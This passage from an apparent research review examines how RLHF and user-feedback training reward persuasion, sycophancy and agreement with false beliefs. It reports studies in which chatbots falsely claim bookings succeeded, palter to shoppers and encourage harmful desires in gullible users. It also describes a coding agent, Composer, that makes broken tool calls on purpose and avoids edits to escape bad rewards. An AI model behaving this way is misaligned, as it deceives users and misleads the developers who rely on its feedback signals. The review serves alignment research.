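These numbers don't translate directly into rating errors, because the participants were in a different position from a paid rater comparing two short replies. The AI had instructions to persuade them, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody asked them to check what they read. Other evidence suggests that the size of the effect depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements,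 with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer who measured how much one model sways its raters could not assume that another model would sway them equally.

Training that rewards persuasiveness can also increase it. In an earlier political experiment described in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, chatbots with extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more convincing than those without it. Their arguments tended to be less accurate the more information they contained.

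### Predicted and actual outcomes

Wen and colleagues' raters misjudged something that was already true or false when they read the answer. But the value of an answer often depends on what the reader does with it, so a rater who scores it immediately has to predict the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this prediction is the problem, because the answer can influence it.

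They define two ways of valuing an answer after a conversation. Let z be the person's state of mind at that point, θ what the person wants, and s the actual state of the world, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. EU(s, z; θ) is the benefit the person can expect from everything that follows.

Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

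In the foresight formula, b(s | z) is the person's own belief about the world, which the conversation helped to form. In the hindsight formula, P(s | w) comes from a separate *world model*, which predicts outcomes from information w that excludes the conversation. The person's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they will do, such as which television they buy.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K. Buying a television is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The television on offer has a 10% chance of having 8K. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the chance is 90%, the shopper buys it. The foresight value, which uses the shopper's belief, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The hindsight value, which uses the actual chance, is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and is worth 0 by either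 formula. The false claim therefore earns more reward than the honest answer when training on foresight, but less when training on hindsight.

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose simulating what the user does next and the outcome, then showing the result to the rater before asking for a score. They tested this on chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing online courses. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the user, the rater and the world model during training.

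With immediate ratings, a chatbot built on Llama-2-7B reached a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of users' purchases averaged −0.71. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true value rose to 0.18. Under immediate ratings, true value was higher (−0.51) when the chatbot learned from a fixed set of comparisons than when it kept producing new replies for a reward model to score. This is consistent with the feedback loop being part of the problem, since a fixed set gives a model fewer chances to learn what sways its raters.

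Two hundred people then shopped with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots would have looked equally good if judged by the satisfaction scores people gave before learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues found that those scores correlated with the true value of the decision among people who used the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but found no significant correlation among people who used the other chatbot. A developer could therefore have learned little or nothing from the second group's scores about whether the advice had been good.

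The method depends on keeping the conversation away from the world model, because if the world model had access to the sales pitch, the chatbot could learn to mislead it as well. The world model doesn't have to be very good. When Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own underlying model, true value still reached 0.12. An error that doesn't depend on what the chatbot says doesn't reward the chatbot for lying about a product, although the chatbot might still learn to steer customers towards products the world model overrates.

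Shopping is also a favourable case, because anyone can look up whether a television has an 8K screen. It may take years to find out whether advice about a career or a medical treatment was good, and a simulation of those years would contain many assumptions that nobody could check in time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture such long chains of consequences.

### What RLHF did to the chatbot's claims

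*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same RLHF-trained models, examines whether the training had made the chatbot worse at recognising the truth or only less inclined to report it. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the feature a customer wanted and recorded how often it claimed the product had that feature.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
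|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before RLHF, the model was about 7.4 times as likely to claim that a product had a feature when it did as when it didn't. After RLHF, it was only 1.4 times as likely. The probabilities it gave on multiple-choice questions about the same features changed much less than its claims to customers. This suggests the training mainly affected what the model reported and left much of its information about the products intact.

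The most damaging behavior after RLHF was *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the customer's decision before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. Fact-checking each statement separately will not catch paltering, because the statements are true.

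The results are not an independent replication because they come from the same models as the earlier study. Misleading language also increased much less outside the shopping task, by roughly 4% to 10% on two other sets of questions. A language model did the labelling for those comparisons. It usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but the judges agreed only slightly with one another.

### Approval for agreeing

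An answer can also win approval without changing the rater's mind, by agreeing with a false belief the rater already holds. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF will increase sycophancy.

If training maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model, the ideal result is a policy that reweights the original one:

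π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

Let r be a reply's reward and β be how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Suppose that, on a prompt containing a false belief, every reply that agrees scores Δ higher than every reply that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). A model that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time when βΔ is 1, and about 65% when it is 2. More generally, training increases agreement exactly when agreement is positively correlated with e^(βr) across the original model's replies. If the original model never agrees with the false belief, the trained model won't either.

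The reward gap in turn comes from comparisons between a reply that agrees and one that corrects. Under the standard model of such comparisons, the gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. Raters can therefore mildly prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction, if they strongly reject a few terrible agreeing replies. For example, if they prefer the agreeing reply with probability 60% in nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.1, and the reward slightly favours correction.

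Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing replies scored higher and fell on the others. Selecting for reward therefore made the model more or less truthful depending on what the reward model had learned from the ratings.

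Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for any reply that agrees with a false belief by just enough to keep such agreement from rising above its original rate. In the simplified example, this penalty is Δ. The developer would need to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement, which users and models often express indirectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it.

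They also conjecture that ratings favour agreement more strongly when the rater wrote the prompt, because the rater is then more likely to share the mistake. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which overweighted short-term signals from users, is consistent with this.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

A developer who asks raters to explain their ratings may still miss bad ones, because raters often don't notice when they are asked to justify a choice they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty raters compared pairs of AI replies and then justified each choice on a new page. Four times per rater, the page presented the rejected reply as the one the rater had selected. Raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps.

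One rater chose a reply explaining that people call Lucifer the morning star because of the planet Venus. The rater was then shown the other reply as if it were the one they had chosen, and praised it for its specific and accurate information, even though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice *choice blindness*, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

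The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, and in ordinary RLHF nobody swaps them. The page also showed only one reply, so raters could not compare the two again. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and some justified the swapped reply with reasons that fitted the one they had chosen. But if raters can sensibly explain a choice they never made, their explanations are weak evidence that they chose for good reasons. A persuasive answer makes this worse by giving raters an explanation before they choose.

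Wu then tested whether a developer would notice bad ratings later, in the reward model, by training reward models on data with a chosen share of the preferences reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to alarm anyone. But the gap in score between good and bad replies halved when 16% were reversed in the smaller of two models, and when 33% were reversed in the larger. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 replies was no better than choosing at random. The reward model's own scores still went up, because picking the highest of 64 scores raises the score whether or not the reply is better.

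Reversing comparisons at random does relatively little damage, because the errors partly cancel out. The damage was far greater when Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons that were hardest to judge, which are also the ones a persuasive argument is most likely to decide. Persuasion pushes all raters the same way, so collecting more ratings won't average out the error.

Replacing human raters with language models also has problems. Nine of the fifteen models Wu tested almost always objected when told, wrongly and without pressure, that they had chosen the other reply. But when someone correctly stated their choice and then pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Some models also needed to see their earlier reasoning to notice a false attribution. Without it, DeepSeek-R1 accepted false attributions 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%.

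### Evidence or authority

The discussion so far has treated a persuaded rater's approval as evidence tainted by the answer being rated. A serious objection is that many ratings express a preference rather than report a fact, so persuasion can change what the system should aim for without corrupting any evidence. Someone who prefers a blunt reply to a gentle one isn't mistaken about anything, and if an answer persuades a rater to value bluntness, the right system to build may now be a blunter one. Similarly, legislators listen to speeches before they vote, and their votes don't count for less because a speech changed their minds.

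*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters may have. They may *extend* the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence* about something independent of them, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have *authority*, in which case their decision gives designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not it reflects some further fact. Persuasion is a source of error in the first two roles, but when raters have authority, it may be an ordinary part of making up their minds.

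The objection is strongest for questions of tone, taste, and how to weigh one value against another. It doesn't apply to whether a program works, because a vote can't make the program pass its tests. Even on questions of value, Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority merely by being a rater. A group might have that authority if it represents the wider population and the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's judgments, but few paid rating projects meet both conditions.

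Raters may also have no settled preferences for persuasion to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding any stable opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater had no preference before reading an answer, the answer can't have corrupted it, but a preference that the answer has just created is also a poor basis for a claim to authority.

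Even where raters have the authority to set the target, their approval doesn't prove that the system has improved, because the decision that sets a target gives no independent information about whether the system has hit it. If approval rises from 50% to 60% after the system's answers have changed what raters want, the developer can truthfully report that more people approve. To claim that the system got better by the raters' original standard, the developer would need a measurement that the answers had not affected.

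A rater's authority also does not settle which of their verdicts should count. In the RLHS experiment, shoppers were satisfied with the misleading chatbot until they found out what they had bought. Both verdicts were their own, but the later one should count more because the earlier one rested on false beliefs about the product, and what the shoppers wanted had not changed. Persuading raters with false information therefore damages their authority as well as their evidence.

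Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and choosing the raters' role for each. A developer could ask people with the right expertise whether an answer is true, and ask a representative group how blunt a true answer should be. If an answer persuaded the experts to abandon a correct judgment, their ratings would be corrupted as evidence. There would be nothing wrong, however, with an answer giving the representative group an honest reason to prefer bluntness.

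## Learning from user reactions after deployment

Most people who respond to a deployed system are users trying to get something done, not hired experts or a representative group. Their reactions cost the developer almost nothing to collect. Some users react on purpose, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Others just carry on, and the developer records whether they keep the code the system wrote, what they type next, and whether they stay in the conversation.

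### From reactions to training signals

Meta runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained models to predict whether a reply would get a thumbs-up, a heart, a thumbs-down, a written comment or another message within ten minutes. Such a model can stand in for the user during training, as a reward model does for a paid rater.

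In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead judges what happened after each of an agent's actions. The judge sees the user's reply, or the result of a command the agent ran, and votes +1, −1 or 0 several times. The majority vote becomes the reward. If a user writes that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also condenses the correction into a hint, and training moves the agent towards what it would have done with that hint in its prompt.

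*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does without a judge. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's reply and o the user's next message. Each token yᵢ of the reply gets a score:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

The numerator is the probability the model gives the token with the follow-up in its context, and the denominator is the probability without the follow-up. Training makes a token more likely when its score is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or a no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. The extra words are less probable given the complaint, so training makes the model less likely to add them next time.

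### How users differ from paid raters

Users choose when to react, unlike paid raters, who score every answer on a list. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, but only 2% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down because most of them just leave, the developer sees 50 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, which is an approval rate of 83% when only 50% of users were satisfied.

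Users also see only part of what the system did. An agent that changes a hotel booking works in a database the customer can't open, so the customer reacts to the agent's account of the change.

Earlier turns can also affect a user's reaction. Someone who reacts to the tenth reply has already read nine others, which may have pleased or persuaded them. By then the system may also know a good deal about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with claims that called for correction, by about 7 percentage points.

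They also found that when a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to ChatbotArena chose the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators from five countries who worked on the Community Alignment dataset chose the less agreeable reply more often, by 2.3 points. The conversations and instructions also differed, so the gap isn't purely due to who was judging, but it fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement more strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves.

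### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing users given the new version with users of the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable results, and it decided to release the update based on those results.

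The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began reverting to the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was much weaker evidence of improvement than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They can show that an update increases approval, but a developer who has just trained a model on thumbs ratings should expect more approval whether or not the answers have improved. The expert testers' judgment was less affected by this problem because the training had not aimed to please them.

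The case doesn't isolate the effect of thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI still considers thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when an A/B test looks good.

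### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

The year before, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in a simulation how much further this kind of training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and give feedback. In each round, they sorted conversations by whether the user had liked them, retrained the model on the sorted conversations, and collected new ones.

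In one of the study's four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk people out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

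In a therapy-like setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged harmful desires such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were "gameable" in this way, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful desires and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

Averages across all users would barely reveal such a group. If 2% of the users in the earlier worked example, who judge correctly 80% of the time, were replaced with users who approve of everything, the likelihood ratio of an approval would fall only from 4 to about 3.7. Among the 2% the ratio is 1, and a model that can recognise these users can learn to behave differently towards them. A model scored by paid raters usually has no information about the person who will score it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

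The obvious remedies did not work well. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

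Williams and colleagues designed users who would reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. The descriptions of gameable users also hinted that they were gullible, although the result held without those hints. The finding is about how such feedback affects a model in training when it exists, and a product with many millions of users could easily have 2% who give it.

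### Composer and the missing reactions

Cursor uses this loop to train its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a five-hour cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor then runs coding tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

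In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Waiting time also fell by 10.3%. Both changes in users' behaviour are small but support each other. Fewer complaints could mean that users had stopped noticing mistakes, but code that breaks a program tends to get deleted eventually.

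Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad reactions without writing better code. One involved tool calls, which agents use to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken tool call, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

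Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because users couldn't reject code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed the change and adjusted the reward. The success rate of the edits it still made would have risen even if its code had stayed the same. In both cases, the output determined whether a bad reaction could enter the data.

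### Why Meta did not train directly on reactions

Meta had millions of users' reactions to its AI characters and a commercial reason to use them, since its aim was to increase engagement. It nevertheless made the preferences of trained annotators its main reward. Nie and colleagues judged the models that predict users' reactions unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

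- Users often skipped the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the models favoured flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions from the type of conversation without assessing the reply.
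- The models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

Meta kept two of the predictions, for a thumbs-up and for a continued conversation, but used them only to help choose which replies to train on.

V12, a failed version of the model, shows that a learned reward can fail to predict what it is meant to predict. Meta tracked how often its reward models preferred a new version's replies to the old version's. For successful versions, they usually did so 50% to 65% of the time on user traffic. V12 reached 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on traffic from internal testers. In the A/B test, the share of people using the characters barely changed (+0.05%), and engagement among those who used them fell by 2.9%. V12 also used too many emojis.

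Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The failure shows that an unusually good score can be a reason for less confidence when the model has been trained to raise that score. It doesn't show how much harm users' reactions did, because annotators' preferences made up most of the reward.

Another of Meta's experiments shows how earlier turns in a conversation can mislead a developer about the source of a problem. The team removed all emojis from the text given to its reward model, so using them could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier turns.

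Seven of the eight versions Meta released after launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. That is a success for a company that wants engagement, but it doesn't show that people benefited from chatting longer.

### A model that learns overnight

The experiments so far either involve real users, whose true outcomes nobody knows, or cover fairly short periods of training. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small Qwen3 models (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year and recorded whether each attempt at a task had really succeeded. The models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good.

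Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy what a user describes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the model started at about 13. The first comparison changed only the judge, with up to five lives per judge.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
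| The model's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The model's own judgment after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no learning) | 14.2 |

Models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. Kongsilp also ran five separate year-long lives in which the model judged its own work after hearing from the user. Their average score peaked at about 52 around day 6. By day 14 it had fallen back to its starting level of 15, somewhat below the score of the two-week lives in the table. It ended the year at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes was still at 61.

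Kongsilp then had a separate small model score the reactions. It saw only the user's request and reaction, not the work itself, and the learning model couldn't change it. This did fairly well with users who reacted plainly. The next set of simulated users behaved more like people, and when the assistant had bought nothing, they gave up politely half the time. One wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me", and the small model gave this the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five lives learned from such messages on their first night, fell to between 0 and 3, and never recovered.

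An improved reader first checked whether the user had clearly judged the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most a tenth of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the model trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp did not establish whether this caused the decline.

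Across 97 two-week lives, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. This overstates the effect of learning from failed attempts, because a model that has already collapsed has only failed attempts to learn from. Among the 72 lives that did not use the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

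The first night gives better evidence because every life began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on one of the readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one never learned from anything.

### A reaction carries only what the user knew

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also ran the models as customer-service agents in τ²-bench, where a simulated customer asks for changes to flights or orders but can't see the database in which the agent makes them. The improved reader interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the customer had sincerely thanked the agent even though it had failed.

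A formula makes the reason clear. Let K be what the user knows about the result. With the output held fixed:

P(Y | T, do(output)) = Σ P(Y | K, output) P(K | T, do(output)), summed over K

Whether an agent's claim is true affects a user's reaction only through what the user knows. If an agent says "your flight is cancelled" and the customer has no other information, the customer knows the same thing whether or not the agent cancelled it. A thank-you is then equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it more accurately can't change that. If one customer in five checks the account before replying, and customers say thanks unless they discover a failure, thanks follow every success and 80% of failures, so the ratio is 1.25.

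Kongsilp's figures from before any training show how much the link between approval and success can vary. On retail tasks, the reader found a clear approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, a ratio of about 8. On airline tasks, it found one after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so approval was evidence against success. One likely explanation is that the right response to some airline requests is to refuse, which doesn't please the user. These figures are based on only 34 approvals in 292 conversations.

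The smaller model completed only 5% of retail tasks. At that rate, even with a ratio of 8, about 70% of the approved conversations would be failures. A weak system that learns only from thanks can therefore learn mostly from failed conversations that it treats as successes, even when the thanks are informative.

After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%, apparently because most of those lessons came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the rest. With three runs of each kind of training, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The clearest gap was on airline tasks, where the models that learned from true outcomes reached 35% and those that learned from reactions averaged 2%.

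All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and real ones may be less polite. The models were tiny by current standards, and a larger one might judge its own work better. Most of what they learned in WebShop was to complete a purchase at all, so one bad lesson could easily undo everything. But a larger reader might not solve the politeness problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that taught the improved reader mistook half of the politely unhappy messages for approval, even though it had written them itself. The point about unseen results doesn't depend on model size.

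### The case for learning from users

Cursor argues that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated environment simply gets a higher score, whereas a programmer who needs working code will object. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard each attempt to game the reward as a bug report. They add that the reward has to capture what users want.

This argument is strongest where users check the work. Programmers run the code and usually find out if it fails. The GPT-4o case also gives the argument some support, because feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise within days what its A/B test had missed. But Cursor caught Composer's avoidance of edits by monitoring how often it edited, and the customers in τ²-bench couldn't report problems in a database they couldn't see.

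Corrections are a better source of evidence than approval because they can contain information the model lacked. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without the user's criticism. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the criticism raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one.

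That measure favours the revisions made with the criticism, because it scores whether they addressed what the user said. On real conversations, the automatic scoring also agreed only weakly with human annotators. The researchers therefore planted errors in good answers, so that they knew the right fix. Criticism that explained or pointed out the error still helped, raising the average repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one. However, the simulated users knew exactly what was wrong, which makes them better critics than most people.

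Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. In the real conversations where only the revision made with criticism had resolved the issue, a strong judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on that judge might conclude that users' criticism was useless.

The hindsight method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* turns users' corrections into lasting changes in the model. After training on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on tests of following instructions and also improved on several other tests. Training on a random sample of conversations gave smaller gains and slightly worse results in mathematics and coding. When a follow-up was unrelated to the previous reply, the method's scores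 were close to zero and the model barely changed.

These results don't test the feedback loop, because the users were reacting to replies written by older models rather than by the model in training. The method also can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to push the model towards bad behaviour. In a simulation, users reversed their stylistic preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. That is useful for matching someone's taste, but the model would adapt in the same way to a user who was confidently wrong.

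Users' edits can also be poor training data when they rely on information the model did not have. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that an AI system drafted from consultations and clinicians then edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the system's inputs did not support. For example, a doctor may have added a recent test result. The edit is correct, but a model trained to produce it without access to the result learns to invent results. In an experiment with partly synthetic edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style kept much of the benefit of training on edits and largely avoided this increase.

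### Which reactions resist influence

A specific correction from someone who has checked the result is the reaction an output is least likely to cause by itself, because the user has made the effort to contradict it. Disagreement kept its full strength as evidence in the echoing-user example for a similar reason. A correction may also include a detail that the developer can compare with the system's inputs.

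Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do after they see the result, including purchases, returns, cancellations and repeated requests, because "actions carry no courtesy". A shopper may be polite when giving up, but still hasn't bought anything. Kongsilp hasn't tested this over long periods, which matters because early actions can mislead. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment bought televisions because a chatbot had misled them, so a purchase would have looked like success until a return showed otherwise. Similarly, an edit that remains in a program after tests and later changes is better evidence than one a programmer has just accepted.

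Thanks and thumbs-up are weaker evidence that an answer was right, because politeness, flattery or a false report of success can produce them. They become useful when the developer knows that the user checked the result. Continued use is probably the weakest evidence, because people send another message when they are enjoying themselves and also when the last answer didn't solve their problem.

Even complaints become harder to interpret once a developer trains a model to avoid them. In the booking simulation, users complained when the chatbot mentioned an error. After training, the chatbot no longer mentioned the error, but the error still occurred. The drop in complaints was therefore no evidence that the bookings worked, though any remaining complaint would have been good evidence of a problem.

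## Training on self-generated answers and text

A developer can have the model label its own answers instead of relying on raters or users. This costs little and works on problems that nobody has solved, but it removes the last independent judgment from the training process. Something similar happens by accident when a later model trains on web text that an earlier model wrote.

### Rewarding the majority answer

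In the most common version, the model attempts the same problem many times, often 64. The most frequent final answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every attempt that reached it. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) because a model can use it to practise on the test problems themselves. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expected the training to help as long as the most frequent answer in each round is better than a typical single answer. This is often true at the start, because correct solutions lead to the same answer while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

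The trouble comes from mistakes that agree. Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the model's probability. The reweighting formula from the discussion of sycophancy applies here too. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, so each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^β. With β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.72:

| Round | Odds on the wrong answer | Probability |
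|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 92% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 97% |

Nobody has checked the answer. The votes would have come out the same way if the 60% had been on a correct answer, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The training also breaks the expected-belief rule, because anyone could have predicted the rise to 80% before counting the votes.

The table assumes that each round trains the model all the way to the best policy for that round's reward, whereas real training takes a smaller step in the same direction. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, proved that if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. The final model keeps only the lines of reasoning that led to the first majority answer, in their original proportions. Zhang, Yao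 and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, proved a similar result for the most likely answer, whether right or wrong. They also point out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

Taking more samples solves only part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong from cases where a small sample fails to identify the most probable answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. A majority vote over eight samples, with ties settled by a coin toss, picks the less probable answer 29% of the time, compared with about 5% for 64 samples. The extra samples help if the more probable answer is right, but if it is wrong, they make the vote more likely to choose it.

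### How often the majority is wrong

False majorities are common on hard problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for each of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, a set of competition questions. The majority answer was wrong on 66 problems (49%). Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the share of false majorities rises sharply with difficulty.

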